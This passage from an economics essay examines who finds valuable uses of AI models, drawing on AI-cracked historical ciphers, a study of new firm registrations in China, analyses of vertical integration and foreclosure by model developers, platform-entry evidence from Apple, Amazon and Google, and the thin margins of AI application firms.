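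The historical ciphers fit the ecosystem argument better, because many people were searching at once. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that non-specialists solved dozens of them that autumn. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. One of these people, Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which usually requires different specialists.

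Specialists were using AI on old ciphers before the amateurs began. In August, BBC Mundo's *La IA al rescate de la historia* (2026) described a team of cryptologists and linguists using it on thousands of coded documents. Newcomers could also find ciphers to work on in Tomokiyo's list. Then, in the autumn, a capable general model let people without the specialists' training work through a public list of problems, and few of them needed local knowledge to do so.

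Some of the solutions may be wrong. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, relayed a report that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. A reader soon linked to a claimed refutation. A short cipher can have several plausible readings, so a fluent translation does not prove that the cipher has been solved.

Central developers have few disadvantages when a problem is public and its answer is easy to verify, and they have led much of the AI work in research mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Many researchers had expected it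 to be 2. OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4 in October, and the November paper proved that no method can do better. Mathematicians had been trying to find the exponent for decades, so OpenAI did not have to discover what anyone needed, and a computer could check the central result.

### What the ten cases support

Outsiders were the first to show that most of these uses worked. That proportion means little, though, because it depends on which uses are listed and how they are grouped. Treating all the coding tools as one use would remove two cases in which outsiders came first, and including image generation or voice assistants would add cases in which the developers did. The sample is also biased toward successful uses that attracted publicity. A student whose game nearly bankrupts a laboratory makes a good story, whereas a firm that finds a profitable use for AI in its own warehouse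 has reason to keep it secret, and failed uses have mostly been forgotten.

Most of these uses were easy to imagine before anyone could build them. Films and novels already featured talking computers and artificial companions, and GitHub's engineers wanted to generate code automatically years before they could. People misjudged when the technology would be good enough and how many others would want it. Step-by-step prompting is the only one of the ten that seems to have surprised nearly everyone, and it is more a way of using a model than a use. The best-known uses therefore give only modest support to the premise that valuable uses cannot be foreseen.

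These cases give even less support to the premise about local knowledge. The outsiders were mostly programmers, game designers and hobbyists with technical skills, and hardly any of them drew on knowledge of a particular trade. This may be because programmers got access to the models first, or because they publish what they make. People in other trades may also not have found much yet.

Access to the models mattered in nearly every case, because an ecosystem can find only the uses that its suppliers let it try. Walton needed OpenAI to release GPT-2 in full, Rohrer lost his project when OpenAI withdrew his access to GPT-3, and GitHub had early access that other firms lacked.

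### New firms in China

Case histories cannot show whether ordinary businesses are also looking for uses of AI. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, approach this question differently, by asking whether generative AI led people to start more companies. They used official records of 12.8 million firms that registered in China between 2021 and 2024.

The records do not show which founders used AI, so the study relies on location. Cai and colleagues divided China into 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometres each. They counted a hexagon as exposed to AI if an organisation there had applied for at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019, on the theory that people nearby would be quicker to use the new tools. About 6 per cent of the hexagons qualified. The study then compared the change in registrations after ChatGPT's release in exposed hexagons with the change elsewhere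 in the same city:

effect = (after − before, in exposed hexagons) − (after − before, in other hexagons)

If registrations rose from 20 to 27 a quarter in an exposed hexagon and from 3 to 5 in its neighbours, the effect would be 7 − 2 = 5 firms. The actual estimate was 5.04 extra firms per exposed hexagon per quarter, which adds up to about 410,000 over two years, or 6 per cent of all firms that registered in China. Registrations of small firms (less than 1 million yuan of registered capital) rose by 7.70, while those of larger firms fell by 3.12.

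The increase was largest in industries that might apply AI but do not produce it. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's figures, account for some industries always having more new firms than others.

| Industry | Extra firms per exposed hexagon per quarter | Share of all new firms | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 1.63 | 16% | 32% |
| Business services | 0.98 | 9% | 19% |
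| Technology promotion and application | 0.87 | 10% | 17% |
| Wholesale | 0.45 (uncertain) | 16% | 9% |
| Software and IT | 0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) | 4% | 1% |
| Building construction | −0.16 (not distinguishable from zero) | 2% | −3% |

Cai and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score the kinds of business that firms described in their registrations. Firms likely to apply AI accounted for 3.32 of the extra registrations and other firms for 1.72, although the two groups were about equally common. Firms likely to supply AI, for example by building models or data centres, accounted for only 0.85, partly because they make up just a fifth of new firms. Relative to each group's usual number of registrations, the increase was 87 per cent for suppliers and 109 per cent for all other firms.

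The result passed several checks. The researchers found no clear effect in hexagons with unusually many patents outside AI, or in hexagons they randomly labelled as exposed. Leaving out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong reduced the estimate only to 4.0. A few extreme hexagons affect it more. Capping the highest 0.1 per cent of values cut the estimate to 2.52, or about 3 per cent of new firms instead of 6. In one hexagon, more than 9,600 small firms registered in a single quarter, which looks more like bulk registration at a few addresses than a burst of new ideas.

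Other events could explain part of the increase. China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. The study controls for anything that affected a whole city equally, but business districts with AI companies may have recovered differently from suburbs. A company law passed in December 2023 required shareholders to pay in their promised capital within five years, which gave founders a reason to register smaller amounts. Some founders may also have registered in an exposed district instead of another part of the same city, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

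The evidence that AI acts as a co-founder is weaker than the evidence for the overall increase. New firms in exposed hexagons had 0.016 fewer executives on average, or one fewer for every 62 firms. The share of founders who had started another company in the previous three years fell by 0.4 percentage points, from about 27.5 per cent. Both changes are in the direction Cai and colleagues expected, but they are tiny.

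If AI did cause much of the increase, there are now more independent firms that could search for uses, which the ecosystem argument depends on. But the study doesn't show that the new firms found any new ones. A shop that opens because a chatbot can write its advertisements, for example, uses AI as millions of people already do. The records also don't show how many of the new firms made a profit.

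### A few large uses or many small ones

Nobody has published a count of AI's uses weighted by value, and an unweighted count can be misleading. Suppose outsiders find nine uses worth $1 billion each and a developer finds one worth $20 billion. The outsiders have found 90 per cent of the uses but only 31 per cent of the value.

The most prominent uses so far look concentrated. Conversation and coding dominate, a few companies sell the leading products, and programmers are a small part of the workforce. This evidence suggests that someone looking in 2020 for the most valuable uses of language models would have done well to study programmers rather than niche industries such as plumbing wholesale.

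Who found the main uses depends on whether ChatGPT counts as one use or many. One person may use it to contest a parking fine and another to plan a week of deliveries. Most of these uses are probably worth little individually, but together they could be worth more than coding. Chatterji and colleagues' 60 task categories are too broad to show how many distinct uses there are, because each could contain thousands of different uses or the same one repeated many times.

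The early uses may also be unrepresentative of later ones. In Bresnahan's account of computing, the obvious uses came first and the most valuable ones later. Altman has said that the products people know how to build lag far behind what the models can do, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. He has an interest in saying so, and supporters of the ecosystem argument could keep promising better uses indefinitely. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of firms, identify the AI applications that earn or save them the most, and trace where each idea came from. If most of the value came from features that model developers designed, or from ideas copied from other industries, the case for local discovery would be much weaker.

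## When the model developer builds the application itself

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned uses they noticed among their customers into products of their own, which now compete with other customers' applications. Independent firms have reason to fear this. But there is also an economic case for one firm owning both the model and the application, because separate firms may invest too little in each.

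### Why separate firms invest too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"*, described two spillovers that hold back a general-purpose technology. The vertical one is between the technology's developer and each sector that uses it. A better model makes it worthwhile to improve the applications, and vice versa, but each side pays the whole cost of its own improvements and keeps only part of the gain.

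Suppose a developer could make its model better at reading photographs, and a software firm could redesign its ordering tool for plumbing wholesalers around photographs. Each improvement would cost $400,000. Either alone would be worth $300,000, but both together would be worth $1 million, so making both would produce a net gain of $200,000.

If the two companies split the value equally, neither will invest. Even if the developer is sure that the software firm will invest, its own improvement adds $700,000, of which it keeps $350,000, less than the improvement costs. The software firm faces the same calculation. A different split doesn't help, because each company needs at least 57 per cent of the value to cover its cost. A single owner would receive the whole gain and make both improvements.

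Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that changing the technology's price cannot solve this problem. If the developer charges only what it costs to supply each customer, users have the right incentive to invent, but the developer earns no return on its research. If it could charge every customer the full value of the technology, it would have the right incentive to do that research, but users would gain nothing from their own inventions.

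The other spillover is horizontal, between the sectors that use the technology. When one industry buys more of it, the developer has more reason to improve it, and every other industry benefits from the improvement. No industry takes that benefit into account, so each buys too little. A customer with unusual needs can partly make up for this. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Defense Department was willing to pay for electronic components well beyond what anyone could yet make. IBM and the telephone company Bell also helped drive basic advances in microelectronics. Programmers may play a similar part in AI, if the training that makes a model better at long coding tasks also makes it better at working through a wholesaler's orders.

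A developer that owns a coding tool will count the tool's profits when it decides how much to spend on its next model. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's analysis, when the developer and one sector agree to invest more, all the other sectors also benefit because they get a better technology. But the analysis treats each sector as a single unit. A software firm whose coding tool competes with the developer's might lose more customers than it gains from the better model.

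### Joint ownership requires knowing the use

The developer can coordinate two inventions only if it knows about both. As Jones pointed out, a company cannot buy a partner it has not identified. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg list poor forecasting and the difficulty of enforcement among the limits on agreements between the two sides. Integration is therefore most useful where both sides already understand the application, as they do in coding.

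Companies can also coordinate by telling each other their plans. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg imagine the developer and its users taking turns, each building its next version after seeing the other's latest. If each version takes 12 months, the two sides produce ten versions between them in ten years. If they share enough information to do half the work in advance, they can produce twenty. In the early 1990s, for example, computer makers knew roughly when Intel's next microprocessor would arrive and how powerful it would be, so they could begin designing machines for it.

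Besides microprocessors, Intel made other circuits for personal computers. According to a 1991 Business Week article that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite, these products were not profitable in themselves, but Intel learned from them what its next microprocessors would need. An AI developer could build an application for the same reason, since its own staff would see where the model fails.

A model developer has a reason not to build applications itself when there are many outside programmers. *Platform Ecosystems* (2017) presents a formal model in which a company moves from integration to open contracts with outsiders as their number grows. The supplier can gain from parallel search because more outsiders mean more chances of success, so risky innovations with many programmers can be more profitable than safe ones with few.

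### Removing the fee but losing the choice

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer sells an application firm access to its AI model for a fee per use. The firm spends money adapting the AI model to its product, for example by writing instructions, connecting data and testing the results. In a second period, a rival developer offers another AI model, and the firm decides whether to switch.

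The fee discourages adaptation because the application firm keeps less of the revenue from each use. In the first period, its most profitable level of effort is

effort = (1 + openness) × (revenue per use − fee) ÷ (2 × cost of effort)

Openness here means the information, tools and rights that the developer provides to make adaptation easier. In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical illustrations, revenue per use is 5, the high fee is 2.5, the cost of effort is 1 and full openness is 1.5. The firm's effort is then 2.5 × 2.5 ÷ 2, or about 3.1. If the developer and the firm merge, the fee between them disappears and effort doubles to about 6.3.

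The drawback is that the merged company uses only its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. How much this matters depends on how much the firm has learned that applies only to its first model. Engineers learn where a model tends to fail and which instructions work, and they may have to relearn much of this if they switch.

| What the firm learns about the first model | What the developer does if the companies stay separate | Model used in the second period | Effect of a merger |
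|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Charges a high fee and is fully open | The rival's | Can be harmful |
| More | Charges a high fee but limits openness, so that the firm stays | The first developer's | Beneficial |
| A great deal | Charges a low fee at first and is more open, but not fully | The first developer's | Beneficial |

In the last two rows, the separate firm would have stayed with the first developer anyway, so the merger removes the fee without giving up a better alternative. The merged company's profit, the benefit to consumers and total welfare all rise. In the first row, the firm would have switched developers. A merger can still be worthwhile if it increases adaptation enough in the first period, but if the firm learns very little, the merger can lower all three.

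Rules that require openness can also reduce welfare. A developer in the last row charges a low fee because it expects to keep the firm's business. If the law makes it fully open, the firm will switch to the rival, so the developer charges a high fee while it can. The firm may then adapt the first model less, even though adapting it has become easier. The welfare loss can disappear if the firm can take some of its experience to the new model.

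Xu and colleagues suggest a way to measure that experience. Teams that have used one model for different lengths of time would do new tasks with both that model and a rival's. Their savings on each would show how much they had learned and how much of it transferred.

The analysis assumes that someone has already thought of the application. It includes only one application firm, so a merger does not reduce the number of firms looking for new uses. Its results also depend on the merged company refusing to use other models. When Xu and colleagues let the merged company use the rival model for some of its work, a merger did less harm. Many companies mix models in practice. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers.

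### Disadvantaging a customer without raising its price

A developer that sells both a model and an application may profit by making its customers' applications worse. Economists call this foreclosure. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, describes several ways to do it without raising prices:

- The developer can give its own application faster or more reliable service, or let it process longer documents.
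- Its assistant can send users' requests to the developer's own tools. If a plumber asks for a valve, for example, the assistant might choose the developer's ordering service over the software firm's.
- It can reserve its most capable model for itself and selected partners.

Customers would find slower service harder to prove than a price rise, since a shortage of computing capacity could have the same effect.

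The temptation depends on what the developer would lose. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers use the software firm's ordering tool, and the developer earns $30 a year from each by supplying the model. The developer also sells its own ordering tool, which earns it $100 a year per customer. If it slows its service to the software firm and 200 wholesalers switch to the developer's tool, it earns an extra $70 from each, or $14,000 a year. But the software firm may react by moving its other 800 customers to a different model, which would cost the developer $24,000 a year.

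| Chance that the software firm changes models | Gain from new customers | Expected loss of model sales | Net effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14,000 | $2,400 | +$11,600 |
| 50% | $14,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 |
| 90% | $14,000 | $21,600 | −$7,600 |

Easy switching therefore protects the software firm even if it never switches. Besanson's model leads to the same conclusion. In it, the developer has more incentive to discriminate when its own application is more profitable and when the AI model matters more to the product's quality. The developer has less incentive when it earns more from selling access, when poor service drives away more customers, or when software lets a company send its requests to any of several AI models.

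The danger may increase over time, because a developer might treat everyone equally while firms are choosing a supplier, then let the service deteriorate once they have built their products around its model. Suppose the ordering tool earns $200,000 a year with its current model and would earn $180,000 with another, but switching would cost $50,000. Considering only the next year, the software firm would stay unless its earnings fell below $130,000. Firms that anticipate this may never build such a tool, so a developer that wants an ecosystem has reason to make promises it cannot easily break.

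Besanson also scores the leading companies, and puts Google's quality gap at about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the values the paper lists for Google, its formula gives at most 0.16, even before subtracting the sales Google would lose. The scores are therefore better read as Besanson's judgement than as estimates. The model also has only one supplier, and does not distinguish between a customer switching to another developer and a customer going out of business.

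Still, the explanation of incentives is useful. According to Besanson, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in April 2026 came from businesses and programmers, and only about 20 per cent from its Claude chatbot. Giving other companies' chatbots worse service would have risked the larger business to help the smaller one. Coding is different because Anthropic's own coding tool is a large business and competes with products that use the same models.

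Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 that April, some developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse and speculated that the company was diverting computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of capacity or a change in what people asked the model to do could also have made it seem worse. Besanson proposes testing these explanations by sending identical requests through a developer's own product and through the service it sells to others, at the same times of day over several months.

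### What happened on earlier platforms

Older technology companies have faced the same choice between opening their products to outside companies and competing with those companies. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau (2010) studied 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. Some owners let independent companies build devices for their systems, and some also gave up part of their control over the system. Greater access sped up the development of new devices as much as fivefold, depending on how much access outsiders received and how the owner arranged it. Also giving up control had a much smaller effect.

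Selling access to an AI model resembles the policy that worked best in Boudreau's study, while publishing the model's weights is closer to giving up control. The comparison suggests that a developer could gain most of the benefits of an ecosystem while keeping its model closed. But the owners in the study admitted hardware makers, who may have had different worries from a firm whose supplier can read its requests and copy its product.

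Amazon offers more direct evidence about copying, because it lets other companies sell on its website and also sells products itself. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded a large set of products that outside sellers offered, and found that ten months later Amazon had begun to sell 3 per cent of them. It was more likely to choose products with high sales and good reviews, and less likely to choose those that took more effort to sell.

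Zhu and Liu then compared the products Amazon had started selling with similar ones it had not. Amazon's entry increased demand and reduced shipping costs for customers, but it discouraged the affected sellers, who had found the successful products, from expanding on the site. If AI developers behave similarly, popular applications that are easy to copy will be the most exposed to competition from them. An ordering tool that needs years of corrections from plumbing wholesalers should be safer.

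Unlike Amazon, Intel tried not to compete with companies that made products for its microprocessors, according to earlier research described by Zhu and Liu. It entered their markets mainly where it was dissatisfied with what they offered. Those companies had to invest heavily in designs that worked only with Intel's chips, and might not have if they had expected Intel to copy them. Amazon's sellers had usually invested much less in its website, so Amazon had less to lose by competing with them.

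Entry can help the outside firms too. When Google launched its Photos app in 2015, other photography apps on its Android system became 9.6 per cent more likely to release a major update than similar apps that the launch did not affect. Foerderer and colleagues (2018) estimated this from data on 6,620 apps in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*. They concluded that Google had drawn consumers' attention to photography apps in general, giving developers more reason to improve them. Larger and more diversified developers benefited most.

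Outside sellers also gained when JD.com, a Chinese shopping site, introduced competing products. UCLA Anderson Review reports that they raised their prices by 1.2 per cent on average and sold 4.8 per cent more, so their revenue rose by about 6 per cent. JD.com tended to choose cheap and popular products, and there may have been enough demand for these to support both JD.com and the outside sellers.

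However, the possibility of entry can do harm even before entry happens. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, found that when Google became more likely to enter a market, Android developers raised the prices of the affected apps, reduced innovation in them, and moved some of that effort elsewhere. A company that expects to lose a product has good reason to take what profit it can and work on something else.

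These mixed results are partly due to differences between companies and markets. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that new apps from Apple helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, but the results for Google's apps were less favourable.

In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) studied 23 cases in which Apple entered an app market between 2016 and 2021. Developers call this sherlocking because Apple once added the functions of Watson, an independent search app, to its own product, Sherlock. Leyden used software to compare app descriptions and find apps that did something similar to Apple's. Leyden then compared changes in these iPhone apps with changes in similar Android apps and in iPhone apps that Apple had not yet challenged.

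In many markets, Apple's entry had no clear effect on several of the outcomes Leyden measured, but some of those markets were very small. The radio app market contained only three iPhone apps and four Android apps, so even a large effect would have been hard to detect. Many developers also publish on both systems, which could hide some of the effect if Apple's entry changed their Android apps too.

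How Apple entered made a large difference. In 14 cases it released a separate app, and in the other nine it added a feature to the phone's operating system, which every user received automatically.

| How Apple entered | Rise in the average price of competing apps | Fall in the share of competing apps that were free |
|---|---|---|
| Separate app | $0.15 | 1.6 percentage points |
| Feature in the operating system | $1.17 | 16.5 percentage points |

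Higher prices might mean that the remaining apps had become better or more specialised, or that developers had given up on casual users and were charging the loyal ones more. Like Apple, an AI developer has two options. It can sell a separate product for wholesalers, or improve its general assistant until customers no longer need a separate product. If the Apple results carry over, improving the assistant would affect application firms much more.

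None of these studies measured how many uses went undiscovered because potential inventors feared the platform's owner. They also cover phone apps and retail goods, which are cheaper to create than a product that changes how a company works. The evidence gives firms with popular, easily copied products good reason to worry about a supplier's entry, but it does not show that such entry generally destroys innovation.

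### Coding agents and workplace assistants

Model developers compete most directly with their customers in coding. In February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, according to Besanson, and it had written about 4 per cent of all public code submissions on GitHub. It also held 54 per cent of the market for AI programming tools. Cursor, Windsurf and Replit sold competing tools that used Anthropic's models, so Anthropic also earned money from its rivals' success.

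Coding suits integration because the developer's own engineers can test the product all day and the quality of a coding tool depends heavily on the model. But that dependence gives Anthropic a stronger incentive to favour its own product.

The developers also sell general assistants for office work. According to Besanson's figures, by spring 2026 OpenAI had more than nine million paying business customers, and Google had sold more than eight million seats of Gemini Enterprise to over 2,800 companies. Anthropic had extended its coding agent into an office product, Cowork. These assistants can take business from a specialised application without matching it in every detail, because customers may accept a slightly worse tool that they have already paid for.

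Connectors, which let an assistant read and use a company's other software, such as its email or stock records, make this more likely. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for building connectors, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it the following year. With a connector to the wholesaler's stock system, a general assistant could answer many questions that once required the ordering tool. But because the standard is open, the wholesaler can also connect a competitor's model to the same records, which makes it easier to switch.

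Developers also help outside firms build products. Xu and colleagues describe how the software company Notion used Anthropic's service for running agents to build one of its own features. A service like this saves the firm work but may make it more dependent on the developer, which now supplies the software that runs the agents as well as the model.

Two companies can be both partners and competitors. Microsoft began offering Claude in part of its Copilot range in September 2025, and in March 2026 it previewed Copilot Cowork, which it built on Anthropic's agent technology. Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, whose own office assistant competes with Copilot. Besanson thinks competition and regulators' attention discouraged Microsoft from favouring OpenAI's models, although it had close ties to OpenAI and controlled software that many businesses would find hard to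 abandon.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected more than 13,000 public documents describing relationships between about 9,700 organisations in AI. They note that companies often have several roles at once, such as supplying computing power, training models and distributing applications. But the data do not include private deals, so they cannot show whether a developer offers a competing customer worse terms than it offers others.

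### Sending engineers to customers

Some developers also send engineers to work with customers, as OpenAI did at John Deere. The engineers can see what usage records do not show, such as why clerks ignore a tool or which exceptions the written procedures leave out.

The cost restricts this approach to large customers. Suppose a team of engineers costs $1 million a year. A manufacturer that expects to save $10 million can easily justify that expense, but a plumbing wholesaler that expects to save $100,000 cannot. An application firm could spend the same $1 million on one tool and sell it to 400 wholesalers, at a cost of $2,500 each. The developer could do this too, but it would first have to decide to prioritize plumbing wholesalers over banks or hospitals.

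If AI agents could do most of the engineers' work, the developer could afford to serve much smaller customers. It could then collect knowledge from many trades at once, the kind of centralisation Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect. The wholesaler would still have to let the agents see its records and spend time correcting their mistakes.

### Restricting access for competitors

A company that relies on a competitor's models can lose access to them. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude models it gave Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that the company had received less than five days' notice. News reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short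 of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

Both reasons are plausible. A company with limited capacity has to turn some customers away, and few firms would choose to serve a product that their main rival was about to own. But Windsurf lost access because of a purchase that OpenAI never completed. It could still offer other developers' models, and some Claude capacity through other suppliers, but these only partly replaced what its users had lost.

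In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had also withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was normal in the industry. Both companies are model developers, but application firms may have to accept similar terms about competing products.

Developers may also withhold a model for safety reasons, apart from any limits that governments impose. In April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers but gave the more capable Claude Mythos Preview only to about a dozen partners, in a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. Besanson notes that the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. He also notes that Anthropic had explained its purpose and promised a wider release once it had suitable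 safeguards. These facts suggest that Anthropic was genuinely concerned about misuse. But a small security firm outside the programme would still have had to compete against companies with a better model.

A developer can also change how open its models are. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it released its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own applications and a paid service. Firms that had built products on Llama could keep using the versions they had but could not download and adapt the new model. OpenAI became somewhat more open in August 2025, when it published two open-weight models but kept its most powerful ones closed.

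In July 2026 a group of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a letter supporting open weights, arguing that they strengthen competition and help customers avoid being locked in to one supplier. Microsoft hosted the letter, and many of the signatories would gain business if customers moved away from closed models. Xu and colleagues add that open weights protect a firm's access to a model but do not make the firm's experience transferable. Its tests, software connections and working methods may still suit only one family of models.

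## Who keeps the value that AI applications create

An application firm can find a valuable use, build a good product for it and still make very little money. This happened to the British company EMI with the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The scanner was a major advance in radiology, based on research by EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973, lost its lead to later entrants within six years, and had left the business by the eighth year.

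Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, set out to explain why innovators often earn so little while customers and imitators benefit. In a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece bases the explanation on three things:

- how easily others can copy the innovation
- whether the industry has settled on a standard design
- who controls the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a company needs to sell the innovation, such as factories, marketing and after-sales support

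Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied both almost immediately. Royal Crown gained no lasting advantage, because anyone could copy its ideas and few companies could match the marketing and distribution of Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

A complementary asset is worth most to its owner when it is scarce. General factory equipment can make running shoes, so owning it gives a shoe company little power over an inventor. Mazda's rotary engine, by contrast, needed specialised repair shops.

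The plumbing wholesaler's ordering tool is easy to copy, and competitors can rent the same model. The software firm's scarce assets might be its contracts with 400 wholesalers, its records of their clerks' corrections, and the trust it has earned because its tool rarely picks the wrong valve. Teece was writing mainly about manufacturing and marketing, but data and trust can also help a firm keep the value it creates. If the wholesalers already buy their accounting software from a large company, that company could copy the tool and add it to the next contract.

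Companies compete mainly on design while designs are still changing. Once customers agree on what a good product looks like, competition shifts to price, and complementary assets become critical. The firm that discovered the use therefore has limited time to acquire its own customers and data.

### How little innovators keep on average

Most of the gains from innovation go to customers. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that American companies kept as extra profit a tiny fraction of what their innovations were worth to society.

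Nordhaus's method starts from the fact that an innovation lowers production costs. The innovator keeps part of the saving as profit, and customers get the rest through lower prices. As imitators catch up, the innovator's share shrinks. Nordhaus derived equations linking productivity growth to the profits innovators would earn if they kept a given share of the savings, and applied them to data on American businesses outside farming. In the first version of the study, a 2004 working paper covering 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain. He judged that this profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year, so that over time they kept about 2.2 per cent.

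Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year for ever. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and 20 per cent less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9 per cent a year, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the total saving about $1,211, so the innovator keeps the same 2.2 per cent of the value.

Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 per cent is an average, and a few innovators keep far more. Even 2.2 per cent of a $10 trillion gain would be $220 billion. The data end in 2001, before the largest internet platforms earned most of their profits. Nordhaus also compared producers with their customers, so we can't use his result to predict how an application firm and a model developer will divide the value that customers don't get.

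### A $100 subscription

Suppose an application firm charges each customer $100 a month and pays a model developer $75 for the tokens a typical customer uses. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product, is 25 per cent. The remaining $25 has to cover programmers, sales staff and everything else.

| | Subscription | Model cost | Left for the application firm | Gross margin |
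|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $75 | $25 | 25% |
| The model's price halves | $100 | $37.50 | $62.50 | 62.5% |
| Use doubles at the original price | $100 | $150 | −$50 | −50% |
| The model's price halves and use doubles | $100 | $75 | $25 | 25% |
| The model's price halves and competition passes the saving on | $62.50 | $37.50 | $25 | 40% |

Cheaper models make the firm much more profitable only if its customers don't use more tokens and its competitors don't cut their prices. In the last row, the firm's gross margin rises to 40 per cent, but it earns the same $25 as before because the customer gets the whole saving. With a fixed subscription, the firm also bears the cost of heavy use. It can limit that use or charge for it, but either may discourage the experiments through which people find new uses.

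The developer doesn't keep all of the $75 either. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on supplying tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. In the same proportions, about $11 of the $75 would go on supplying tokens and $45 on computing for research and future models, leaving $19 for staff, other costs and any profit.

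### What the companies earn

Model developers have far more revenue than the independent firms that build on their models. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 per cent from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. One of the largest application firms with recent published estimates is Anysphere, which makes Cursor and was independent until August 2026. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Cursor's annualised revenue reached $4 billion in May, up from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025.

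| | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Latest annualised revenue | Operating result, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | $81 billion (end of October) | Loss of $567 million |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $50 billion (end of November) | Loss of $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Cursor | Not published | $4 billion (May, estimate) | Not published |

Anthropic told investors that it had made a profit on an "adjusted" basis, which leaves out some costs. Its loss in the table comes from a headline that accompanies 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue passes $10 billion for the first time"; GameBusiness.jp, 2026) gives the lower figure for OpenAI's loss and also reports that the company's sales to businesses doubled in a quarter. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is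 Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the higher figure. By either figure, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

The annualised figures scale up recent sales to a full year, so they can mislead when sales are uneven. The two developers' revenues also may not be directly comparable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports revenue gross, while competitors report it net. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, a developer reporting gross revenue counts $100, while one reporting net revenue counts $80.

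### The margins of application firms

The venture capital firm Bessemer studied 20 fast-growing AI companies. Many of them came close to $100 million in annualised revenue in their first year of sales, but the average gross margin was only about 25 per cent. Mature cloud software companies usually have gross margins of around 70 per cent. The Chinese business publication LatePost cited the study in an August 2026 article on application firms' margins, which 凤凰网 republished.

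LatePost reported that Cursor's gross margin was −23 per cent in the quarter that ended in January 2026, which matches an earlier report by The Information. That means Cursor spent $123 on delivering its product for every $100 of revenue. Free users cost about another $8, which brought the margin to about −31 per cent, according to LatePost.

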